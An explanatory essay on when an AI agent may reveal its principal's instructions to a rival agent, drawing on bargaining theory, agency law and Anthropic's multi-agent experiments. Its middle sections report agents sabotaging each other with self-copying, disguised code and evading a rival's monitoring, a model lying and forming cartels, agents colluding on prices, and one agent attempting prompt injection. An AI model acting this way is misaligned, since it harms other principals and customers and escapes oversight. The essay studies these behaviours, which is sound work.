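# Should an Agent Disclose Its Instructions to a Rival Agent Serving Another Principal?

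## What an agent's instructions contain and why a rival would want them

An agent is a person or computer program that acts on behalf of someone else, called the *principal*. Estate agents, lawyers and union negotiators are agents, and so is an AI system that a user sends to find a cheaper phone contract. Much of an agent's work is dealing with other agents. A *rival agent* serves a different principal, whose aims conflict at least partly with those of the first. The two agents in a house sale are rivals in this sense, though both want the sale to go through and disagree mainly about the price.

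An agent's *instructions* are everything its principal has told it for the task: the goal, reasons, priorities, limits, deadlines, authority and private facts. A human agent gets these through conversations and letters. An AI agent usually gets them as text, partly in a system prompt (standing directions that the model reads before anything else) and partly in later messages and files. It could therefore send a rival all its instructions, word for word, in a single message, which a human agent could hardly do.

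Lawyers and brokers have long worked under rules about what they may pass on. AI agents mostly have no such rules yet, and they are meeting each other more often. Anthropic, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), warned that dealings between agents could outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

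### Two conflicts

After seeing a similar situation in real use, Anthropic ran an experiment in which three users who shared a program each told an AI agent to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents were copies of the same Claude model, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Each worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the program sat on a fourth. The program was a Python backend, the part of a service that users don't see. One agent might be told to move it to Rust, another to TypeScript, and the third to Go. Over the four hours that Anthropic watched, the agents sabotaged one another, and in some runs they went on to reach a *truce*, an agreement to stop obstructing each other whether or not they have resolved the underlying conflict.

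In the other case, a car sale, a seller tells an agent to accept no less than $12,000, and a buyer tells a different agent to pay up to $15,000. These figures are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each principal would accept. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no sale, and their total gain, here $3,000, is the *surplus* they divide. Each figure depends on the principal's *fallback*, what the principal will do if there is no agreement. The seller might go to a dealer, and the buyer might keep looking. Negotiation texts call the best available fallback the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

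In the car sale, everyone knows what the other side wants and the secret is a price, whereas in the shared program nobody has a price to protect and the secret is the goal itself.

### The layers of a set of instructions

The outermost layer is the principal's existence and identity. This alone could matter a great deal to the agents in the shared program, because a process that keeps deleting your work looks like an attack until you learn that a colleague's agent is running it. But in the car sale, the price may go up if the seller's agent learns that the buyer is a wealthy collector.

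An agent's instructions also contain its goal. A rival that knows this goal can look for an arrangement in which both sides succeed, or at least stop interpreting obstruction as malice. It can also obstruct the agent more precisely, because it knows which step to block.

The reasons behind a goal often matter more to a rival than the goal itself. Suppose one user wants Rust because the service is slow, and another wants TypeScript because the team can read it. A rival that knows both reasons might find that a faster TypeScript version would satisfy both users. But reasons also show how badly a principal wants something. If a seller's agent knows that a buyer needs a car for a job that starts on Monday, it can hold out for a higher price.

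When a deal has several parts (price, delivery date, a set of winter tyres), the instructions also contain priorities among them. A rival that knows these priorities can offer things it values little and the other side values a lot, or demand a lot in return for the one thing the principal cannot do without. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls the first use *value discovery* and the second *value capture*. Both occur in one of its examples, where two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 traded two kinds of resource. When each knew only its own values, they swapped one unit for one. When each also knew which resource the other preferred, they swapped two for two, which doubled the total gain. When each knew the other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, which raised its gain and lowered the total. The researchers selected this exchange as an illustration,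 and the effect of disclosure varied widely between models.

In a price negotiation, a rival most wants to know the other side's reservation value. A seller's agent that learns of the buyer's $15,000 ceiling no longer has to guess how high a price the buyer will accept. Knowing the ceiling also has an innocent use. If it were below the seller's floor, the two agents could find that out at once and avoid wasting time on a negotiation.

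Fallbacks and deadlines determine how long each side can wait. A rival that knows the seller leaves the country on Friday can stall until Thursday evening. A well-disposed rival could use the same knowledge to get the paperwork done in time. Principals sometimes want the other side to know this information, since a seller with a good offer from a dealer usually gains by mentioning it.

Instructions also set the limits of the agent's *actual authority*, which is what the principal has expressly or impliedly permitted it to do. A rival that knows these limits can stop pressing for terms the agent cannot grant and ask for the principal instead. It can also use a limit as a target, for example by demanding $14,000 from an agent that has permission to settle at that amount. For AI agents, the limits are often vague. Colliander (2026) reported in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news story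 that draws on the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

The last items are credentials and facts about third parties. A rival has almost no good use for a password, and in the shared program it could use a login to lock the other agent out. It may have good reason to want some facts about other people. For example, if the seller's brother owns half the car, the buyer's agent needs to know because it will need his signature. But the buyer doesn't need to know that the brother is selling because he is ill, and the harm from disclosing it would fall on someone who took no part in the negotiation.

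### What the agent can do with a question

Suppose the seller's agent asks the buyer's agent how high it can go. The buyer's agent can ignore the question and make its next offer. It can openly refuse to answer, saying that it has a limit but won't discuss it. It can reveal part of what it knows, such as that its principal would pay more than $12,500. It can reveal everything, even by pasting in the buyer's original message. Or it can say something false, such as that $13,000 is the absolute maximum.

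These responses overlap. An open refusal still reveals something, because an agent that declines to discuss its deadline has more or less confirmed that it has one. Partial disclosure can be more or less precise. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish an exact reservation price from coarser signals, such as a ranking of preferences or the fact that some mutually beneficial deal exists. They also describe a mediator that receives the exact figures and constructs an agreement without passing them to the rival. A third party of this kind is a *neutral intermediary*.

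A *leak* is a disclosure that the principal did not permit. An agent can leak information without stating it directly, through a document it forwards or the pattern of its offers. For example, a buyer's agent that raises its offer by $500 at a time and then stops at $15,000 has shown its ceiling. *Over-refusal* is declining a legitimate request out of excessive caution about confidentiality, as when the seller's agent will not give the car's mileage. A rival usually cannot tell a true statement about a ceiling from a false one, so a *verifiable disclosure*, one whose truth the recipient can check, is more useful to the rival than a bare assertion.

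### Agents that already trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each employee's answers went into the system prompt for their agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and negotiated on the company's messaging platform. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later brought in the actual goods. The agents did not consult the employees once trading began, though Anthropic said it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

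Some of these agents readily disclosed their instructions. An agent working for an employee named Rowan advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 for the right one, which was its entire budget. Another agent offered $3 for the ping-pong balls and added that its human had allowed it one purchase under $5, so the seller's agent learned the opening bid and the limit at the same time.

Neither agent visibly got a worse price for being candid. The owner of a worn folding bicycle asked Rowan's agent for about $75, and they settled on $65. In the exchange that Anthropic published, the ping-pong seller accepted with delight and did not try for the other two dollars. But the agents represented colleagues in a friendly office, each had the same $100, and Anthropic noted that it had not made the market especially competitive or adversarial. A used-car dealer's agent might have pushed for more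 money.

One agent in the market also made false statements. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it said it had been slow to reply because of a move. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a human chatting online. So an agent can make false statements to a rival out of confusion as well as strategy.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people judged the deals equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. The experiment did not measure leaks, but principals who can't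 tell that their agent bargained badly probably won't notice that it revealed too much either.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the exercise with books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for a book they would like better. According to Colliander, 201 employees took part. To test how well the agents knew the people they represented, Anthropic had each agent and its person rank the same ten books. They agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with about half expected by chance. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about people's tastes.

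Anthropic also told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference. Some of the gentler agents knowingly took books lower on their person's list so that every agent could bring one home, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rival that knew about such an order could have taken advantage of it. In Project Deal, however, orders to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. A rival would have gained little from learning those orders and far more from learning the prices in the instructions.

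If agents are held back by knowing too little about their principals, the obvious remedy is to tell them more, but this also gives each agent more information that a rival would want. Some rivals will try to get it. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one of them, Colliander reported, an agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart by prompt injection, planting text that the other model would mistake for a command. Anthropic is now asking law firms how human representatives handle such encounters, and is considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

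Erdogan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know that limit so it can tell when to walk away. If the seller's agent learned the limit, it would know how much more it could ask. The information an agent needs to represent someone well is therefore a poor guide to what it should tell the other side.

In the shared program, though, keeping quiet protects very little. Saying "my user asked me to move this to Rust" might stop three agents from wrecking each other's work and lead to a truce. In the car sale, saying "my buyer can go to $15,000" could cost the buyer most of the surplus, and it would break a confidence given only so that the agent could bargain well. In both cases the agent would be repeating to a rival what its principal had told it, and an agent that has just run into opposition may not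 know which situation it is in.

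## Finding out whether hidden goals are causing the conflict

An agent that runs into opposition usually sees only the effects, such as a program it installed disappearing or a seller's agent turning down a third reasonable offer. Before explaining its goals, it needs some idea of why the other agent is behaving this way, because the explanation helps only if the rival's ignorance of those goals is part of the problem.

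### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are *misunderstandings*, in which one agent mistakes another's task for hostility. Suppose a company has one agent clearing old drafts off a shared drive and another writing a report from those drafts. The cleaning agent deletes a file, the writing agent restores it and blocks the cleaning agent's access, and soon each is defending itself against what looks like an attack. The writing agent can end this by saying "I need these until Friday", because the cleaning agent can delete the drafts after that and neither agent would gain anything by lying.

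In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes a similar problem between countries. Neither wants to attack, but each would if it expected the other to. Fearon wrote that this problem "would seem easily resolved by communication".

In a *bargaining conflict*, such as the car sale, the two sides want different things, but both would prefer some outcomes to continuing the conflict or walking away. Disclosure may help, since the agents might learn that the buyer is willing to pay more than the seller's minimum, or that one side cares about the date and the other about the price. But each side also wants a better deal for itself, so it has reasons to withhold information or exaggerate, and the other side knows this.

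In *strict opposition*, whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two programs play poker for a fixed pot. If one shows its cards, the other can use them to play better, or at worst ignore them. So a player can't expect to gain by showing its hand to a competent opponent, and may lose a lot.

Strict opposition is probably rarer than it looks. Two agents may want the same indivisible thing, but they can often take turns, draw lots or pay each other off. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and so avoided wars between families. And if a contest would hurt both sides, they share at least an interest in avoiding it. Yet people, countries and now AI agents do get into damaging fights over things they could have divided.

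### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

Fearon asked why countries go to war when war is costly for both sides. Whatever the result, they would both have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and skipping the fighting. His model has two sides, A and B, dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. On average, then, A gets *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both. The width of this range is the two costs added together, which is the amount the sides save by not fighting. (This assumes that they can divide the prize finely and that neither enjoys gambling.)

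For example, suppose two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Each expects $30 from a fight, so both prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. But if each felt certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of the $100 could satisfy both.

Fearon argues that rational people with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this must come from *private information*, something one side knows and the other doesn't. The two sides could tell each other what they know, but in his account they don't because each also has an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms.

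Suppose two agents both want a block of server time worth 100. If they fight over it by shutting down each other's jobs, each would lose 10, whoever wins. One agent, the proposer, can make the other a single offer. The proposer thinks its rival is equally likely to be strong, with a 60% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 30% chance.

A strong rival expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it refuses any offer below 50. A weak rival expects 30 − 10 = 20, so it accepts any offer of at least 20. The proposer could offer 50, which either rival would accept, and keep 50 for itself. Or it could offer 20, which a weak rival would accept, leaving the proposer with 80. A strong rival would fight, and the proposer, which wins 40% of such fights, would get 40 − 10 = 30 on average. The low offer is therefore worth (80 + 30) / 2 = 55 to the proposer, 5 more than offering 50, even though it causes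 a fight half the time.

If the proposer knew which rival it faced, the two wouldn't need to fight. Suppose they evenly split the 20 they would save by not fighting. A strong rival would get 50 + 10 = 60 and a weak one 20 + 10 = 30.

| | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 50 | Proposer 50, rival 50 | Proposer 50, rival 50 | Proposer 50, rival 50 |
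| Offer of 20 | Fight: proposer 30, rival 50 | Proposer 80, rival 20 | Proposer 55, rival 35 |
| Strength known, savings split | Proposer 40, rival 60 | Proposer 70, rival 30 | Proposer 55, rival 45 |

Both kinds of rival do better in the bottom row than when they face the low offer, but a weak rival does better still if it passes for strong, getting 60 instead of 30. Every weak rival therefore has a reason to call itself strong, and because the proposer knows this, it learns nothing from the claim. It goes back to offering 20, and half the time it gets a fight. Fearon proves a more general version of this. When making a statement doesn't itself lower the speaker's payoff, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears (unless it chooses among demands at random), and the risk of a fight doesn't change.

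The result also depends on the even split. If the proposer could dictate terms, it would offer 50 to a rival it knew to be strong and 20 to one it knew to be weak. It would average 65, and neither rival would get more than it would by fighting. So even when disclosure prevents a fight, the side that discloses may get none of the savings.

The result also depends on how much each side loses by fighting, whoever wins. If each side lost 20 instead of 10, the proposer could offer even a strong rival an acceptable 40 and keep 60. The gamble would still be worth 55, so the proposer would play safe. It switches when the loss reaches 15 each. Hidden information is therefore more dangerous when fighting does less damage. Fights between software agents may seem to the agents to involve very little loss, since an agent can redo an hour's work without getting tired or bored, although its principal still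 has to pay for the computing and wait for the result.

### True warnings and costly secrets

Fearon's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. In July 1914, German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

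Japan faced another difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even if it attacked immediately. If the Russians had known what he knew, they might have offered better terms. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and if Japan had convincingly explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. An agent in a similar position might be able to prove that it can block its rival, but only by showing the rival what to defend against.

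Hidden information doesn't always lead to fighting. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the server example, the rival always has a secret and a weak rival always has a reason to lie, yet the low offer leads to a fight only when the rival happens to be strong. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a rival that isn't fighting has nothing to hide.

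Rational rivals may also fight because of a *commitment problem*, Fearon's other main explanation, in which both sides know everything relevant and still can't trust each other to keep a deal. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can safely turn around. In his model, no peaceful division is stable if striking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting as a share of the prize. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, that means an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.

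Agents with administrator rights over the same computer may well be tempted to move first, because whichever does can lock the others out. Telling each other their goals would not remove that temptation, but it might help agents that have mistaken each other for attackers and aren't set on winning by any means necessary.

### What happened in the shared program

Anthropic's shared-program experiment gives some idea of how AI agents behave when their goals are hidden from each other. *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, lists the six Claude models tested: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, 720 in total. In every episode, three copies of one model worked for up to four hours in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and at first none of them knew about the others.

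*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately gave the agents incompatible tasks and administrator rights. The researchers also set up no channel for the agents to talk, so an agent that wanted to explain itself had to leave a note somewhere in the shared system and hope the others would read it.

All six models quickly concluded that someone was impeding their work on purpose. They closed each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised hostile code as something harmless or as the work of another agent. Some of this code could copy itself. The agents also protected their own work more and more aggressively, which presumably confirmed the others' suspicions.

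Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, and by *passivity* if all but one refused to go on. It ended in a *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120, which is the only exact share in Anthropic's text. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

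More capable models did not always reach truces more often. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest truce rate, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, although Sonnet models are generally less powerful than the Opus and Mythos models of the same period. Anthropic also found that the Mythos models often locked the others out before they resolved anything, so greater capability can help an agent win a conflict quickly as well as settle it.

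The agents that made peace did so mostly in writing. They left messages in text files and in the short notes that programmers attach to each change in a program. They apologised for what they had done, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. They also removed their hostile code. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

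These messages dealt with two conflicts. The agents sabotaged each other largely because each mistook its colleagues' work for an attack. But their users also wanted the program in different languages, and it could end up in only one of the three. Explaining their instructions could clear up the misunderstanding, but it couldn't settle which user should get their way. Some agents asked a human to decide, and some Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest whose losers abandoned their users' requests.

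### Did disclosure end the fighting?

Anthropic's account partly supports the idea that the agents fought because they didn't know each other's goals and stopped when they found out. The agents that broke out of the conflict did so after recognising that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to those models' repeated failure to consider what the others wanted.

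But the experiment did not test disclosure. Anthropic varied only the model, so it couldn't compare these agents with agents that knew each other's instructions from the start or agents that couldn't leave notes. The agents that explained themselves may already have been inclined to stop. The definition of a truce also requires all three agents to agree, which they can hardly do without communicating, so truces and messages would occur together even if the content of the messages made no difference.

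Some agents kept fighting after they had worked out what a rival wanted. One Opus 4.6 agent, which was moving the program to Rust, knew that another agent wanted TypeScript. It planned to use this knowledge to get past the rival's monitoring by making its own version look like the TypeScript one. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It was tempted anyway, because the alternative seemed to be an endless struggle over the same program. Both agents knew what the other side wanted, but they may have had no reason to think that it would stop fighting if they did.

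Differences in training could also explain much of the result. One LessWrong user who shared the study guessed that Anthropic had deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. Training can change how Claude treats rivals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that after Anthropic trained a model to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten competitors and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training, along with some business training, out of Opus 4.8. Training can presumably also produce agents that apologise to each other.

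Mythos 5 might also just be better at using what other agents know. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice, and the facts that pointed to the right one were spread among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and the other models' groups only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Most groups failed to use what their members knew, even though the agents had no conflict and no reason to hide anything. But skill at pooling facts can't fully explain the truces either, because Sonnet 5 was much worse at it than Mythos 5 and still made peace more often than every other model except Mythos 5.

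In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access, which Anthropic counted as a truce. The winning agent explained itself while it had complete control, when it had little to fear from rivals knowing its plans, and the others had little choice but to accept. These episodes are mildly encouraging because the winner could have kept the program to itself, but they are weak evidence that an agent can end a conflict with an equally powerful rival by talking to it.

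The agents in each episode were also copies of one model, so each could expect the others to reason much as it did. In another Anthropic experiment, for example, 18 of 30 copies of Claude independently gave their branch of a program the same name. An apology that would persuade one copy will probably persuade another, whereas an agent from a different company might read it as a trick or a sign of weakness. But similar agents can still end up in conflict. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could talk to each other, and they still all betrayed at the same time.

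The 98% figure also doesn't measure how often agents outside the laboratory would make peace. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that real agents seldom have both contradictory tasks and full control of the same machine, and describes the set-up as closer to a stress test. The experiment shows that agents can escalate a misunderstanding into sabotage and that some can later end the conflict by explaining themselves. To find out how much the explanation contributes, someone would have to give half the agents an accurate note about the others' instructions and compare how the episodes end. Repeating this with agents from several companies would be better still.

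### How an agent can tell what it is facing

An agent can often learn something about the cause of a conflict before it discloses its instructions. If its work keeps disappearing, it can look at what replaces it. An intruder might copy data or hide its activity, but three agents that keep installing versions of the same program in different languages are fairly obviously carrying out assigned tasks. The agent can also check whose account made the changes and whether that person works for the same company. Such evidence suggests a misunderstanding, or at least a dispute between colleagues that their employer could settle.

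The agent can then consider whether the rival would behave differently if it knew the agent's goal. The cleaning agent would leave the drafts alone. A car seller who learned that the buyer wanted a family car might suggest a different model, but would still want a high price. A poker opponent would just use the information to play better. The agent can also learn something by asking the rival a simple question about its task, although in a bargaining conflict weak rivals tend to exaggerate their strength.

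The rival's reaction to a first, harmless disclosure is also evidence. An agent that stops deleting files when it learns who owns them was probably mistaken about the owner. One that replies with a proposal is trying to bargain. If the rival carries on as before, its goals may be strictly opposed, it may not believe the disclosure, or it may never have seen the message, especially if the only channel is a note in a shared folder.

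Some rivalries should continue even when the agents could easily end them by talking. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete to sell the same product, which they all bought at the same cost. When they could talk privately, one pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. This benefited the sellers at their customers' expense. Anderson sees a difficult balance, since people will want agents that avoid pointless fights without colluding. An agent that meets a competitor's agent in a market may find that they could both profit by comparing instructions, but sometimes they shouldn't, because their customers would lose out.

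## Checking whether the principal permits disclosure

An agent may not be free to disclose its instructions, even when explaining them would end a conflict. Its principal normally gave it the instructions so that it could do a job, and the principal decides who else may see them. The agent therefore has to check whether it has permission before it considers whether disclosure would help.

An agent has reason to ask its principal before disclosing instructions, even when disclosure seems obviously helpful. In *Disloyal Agents*, DeMott (2007) argues that only the principal can judge how best to serve the principal's interests. In one of her examples, a gambler secretly promises a jockey $5,000 if the horse wins. The horse's owner wants it to win too, but may also want to spare it for later races, and the promise could tempt the jockey to ride it too hard. The jockey has breached his duty even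 if the horse wins. An agent that wants a quick agreement can misjudge its principal's interests in a similar way. It may be sure that naming the seller's $12,000 floor will close the sale, but not know that the seller hopes to sell the same buyer a second car next week.

### Secrets in agency law

The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the usual guide to these questions in the United States. It is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. Agency is a *fiduciary* relationship, which means the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Under section 8.05, an agent must not use or pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's.

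An agent needs its principal's permission even for a disclosure meant to help the principal. The wording above seems to allow some of these disclosures, since a seller's agent that mentions its principal's deadline to speed up the sale isn't obviously serving itself or the buyer. But under section 8.09, an agent may act only within its actual authority and must obey the principal's lawful instructions.

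That permission can be *express* or *implied*. An agent has express authority to do what the principal directly told it to do, and implied authority to do whatever that task requires. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law textbook, gives the example of an agent who is told to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not a new gaming system, because no reasonable person would think the delivery required one.

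Disclosure works in much the same way. An agent buying a car has to say which car it wants and how much it is offering, but not how much more it could offer. Under section 2.02, the agent must also follow what it knows the principal meant. It may rely on how a reasonable person would understand the principal's words in context only if it doesn't know what the principal meant. A seller who tells their agent "between you and me, I'd take twelve" has forbidden it to repeat the figure, even without using the word "confidential".

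An agent can also exceed its authority without noticing. Open Casebook describes a photographer's business manager who may deposit cheques but believes she may not bind the photographer to other agreements. She endorses and deposits a magazine's cheque, which has a printed statement on the back that endorsing it releases all claims. She has authority to deposit the cheque but, as she understands her job, not to give up the photographer's claims. An AI agent could make the same sort of mistake by forwarding a buyer's email to prove that the buyer is serious, if the email also contains the buyer's price ceiling.

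A principal can consent to a disclosure that would otherwise be disloyal. Under section 8.06, the agent must ask in good faith and tell the principal every material fact it knows. The consent must cover either a particular act or a specified type of act that fits the ordinary course of the work. DeMott adds that open-ended advance consent to disloyal conduct has no effect. If a user clicks through terms that let an agent share information "as it sees fit", those terms do little to justify telling a car dealer the user's price limit.

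In DeMott's account, a defining feature of agency is that the principal can give new instructions partway through, even after promising not to. So a buyer who lets the agent mention its price ceiling in the morning can forbid it at noon.

### How far Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer go

Lawyers work under more detailed rules, which each state adopts in its own version of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules of conduct. Model Rule 1.6 covers confidentiality. The comments in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) extend it to all information relating to the representation, wherever the lawyer learned it, and to any statement from which someone else could reasonably work out that information. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, the ABA has advised that a lawyer who asks for help on an email list needs the client's informed consent even to describe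 a case hypothetically, if readers would be reasonably likely to infer whose case it is. By that standard, almost everything in an AI agent's instructions would be confidential, including the goal.

Under the ABA's wording, given in the Criminal Defense Wiki's *American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2010), a lawyer may reveal this information only if the client gives informed consent, the client has impliedly authorised the disclosure as part of the lawyer's work, or a listed exception applies.

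Consent is *informed* when the client agrees after hearing about the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. A lawyer who asks, "May I tell them you need the money by June?" must also make sure the client understands that the other side may then stall until the end of May.

The exceptions are mostly about preventing harm or protecting the lawyer. A lawyer may reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to prevent or repair serious financial damage from a crime or fraud in which the client used the lawyer's services. Lawyers may also reveal what is necessary to get advice about their own duties, defend themselves against accusations, obey a law or court order, or check for conflicts of interest when they change firms. Unlike the ABA, North Dakota requires lawyers to disclose information in the cases involving death or serious injury. If a client has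 accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply and people are still in danger, a lawyer there must tell the authorities. Even when an exception applies, lawyers should reveal no more than necessary and, if practicable, first try to persuade the client to put things right.

None of these exceptions covers a lawyer who simply thinks candour would get the client a better deal. That lawyer needs consent or implied authority, which is quite broad under Comment 5 to the rule. A lawyer may make whatever disclosures are appropriate in carrying out the work, unless the client's instructions or special circumstances limit that authority. In some situations this may include admitting a fact that nobody can properly dispute, or making "a disclosure that facilitates a satisfactory conclusion to a matter".

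Taken alone, that phrase could justify almost any disclosure. Telling the seller's agent that the buyer will go to $15,000 would help conclude the matter, but at a price that favors the seller. New York's version of the rule, which the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 991* quotes, is more precise. A disclosure with implied authorization must advance the client's best interests and be either reasonable in the circumstances or customary among lawyers.

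*Done Deal* (Fucile, 2022) quotes a 1994 opinion on negotiation in which the ABA concluded that a lawyer who volunteers weaknesses in a client's case without the client's consent is probably failing to represent the client diligently, and possibly also breaching confidentiality. Spahn (2000) summarises another ABA opinion, under which a lawyer may not reveal the limits of the lawyer's settlement authority, even to a judge, unless the client agrees, and the judge may not demand that information.

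Whether Comment 5 would cover a lawyer who tells a rival "I was told to do X" therefore depends on X. Suppose a client wants a neighbour's fence moved. The lawyer can hardly negotiate without saying so, and "I was told to get the fence moved" reveals almost nothing new. It may even help by reminding the neighbour that someone other than the lawyer can change the demand. But "I was told to settle before the trial at almost any price" reveals a weakness, and no lawyer could reasonably assume that the client would want the neighbour to hear it.

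Many instructions combine a demand with information that the other side could exploit. A client might email a lawyer, "get the fence moved before we put the house on the market in March". The demand is to move the fence, and the March listing is a deadline that the neighbour could use as leverage. Comment 5 would probably let the lawyer state the demand, but not forward the client's email.

### Estate agents, diplomats and hidden principals

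Estate agents have a similar duty. Oregon Realtors, a trade association, says confidentiality means not telling others anything the principal doesn't want disclosed or that would harm the principal, but doesn't require an agent to be dishonest. Under Oregon's statute, what a client says about price, terms, finances and motivation is confidential. So an agent may advertise that a house is for sale, but not that the owners would take $20,000 less because they are divorcing.

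DeMott describes how the law professor Warren Seavey bought a house in 1926 for $500 more than the lowest price the owner had told her agent she would accept. The agent kept the $500, which was disloyal to the seller. But DeMott points out that if the agent had been working for Seavey, he would have had a duty to tell Seavey the seller's minimum. An agent therefore can't safely reveal its principal's limit to a rival agent "in confidence", because the rival has a duty to tell its own principal the material facts it learns.

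Diplomats keep proof of their authority separate from their instructions. In a document called *full powers*, a government names someone to negotiate or sign a treaty for it. The diplomat can show this document to the other side without revealing what terms the government would accept. An AI agent's authority and instructions are often in the same text, so an agent that pasted its system prompt to prove whom it represents would reveal both. The signed document that Anthropic has explored, similar to a power of attorney, could avoid this if it left out the principal's price limits and reasons.

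However, a principal who keeps a limit secret may be bound by an agreement that breaks it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a government whose diplomat agrees to a treaty in breach of a restriction on their authority can't use that breach to escape the treaty unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. A user who privately tells an AI agent never to pay more than $15,000 might face a similar problem if the agent agrees to $16,000.

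Some agents conceal even whom they serve. Kleinberger (2011) gives the example of Mr Jaggers, the lawyer in *Great Expectations* who passes money to Pip from an unnamed benefactor. Pip knows that he has a benefactor, but when a principal is *undisclosed*, the other side doesn't know that the agent is acting for anyone else. In the 1960s, for example, Disney bought much of its land in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names, because owners would have asked for more if they had known who was buying. According to a comment on the ABA's truthfulness rule, quoted by Fucile, negotiators don't ordinarily treat the existence of an undisclosed principal as a material fact, unless hiding it would be fraud.

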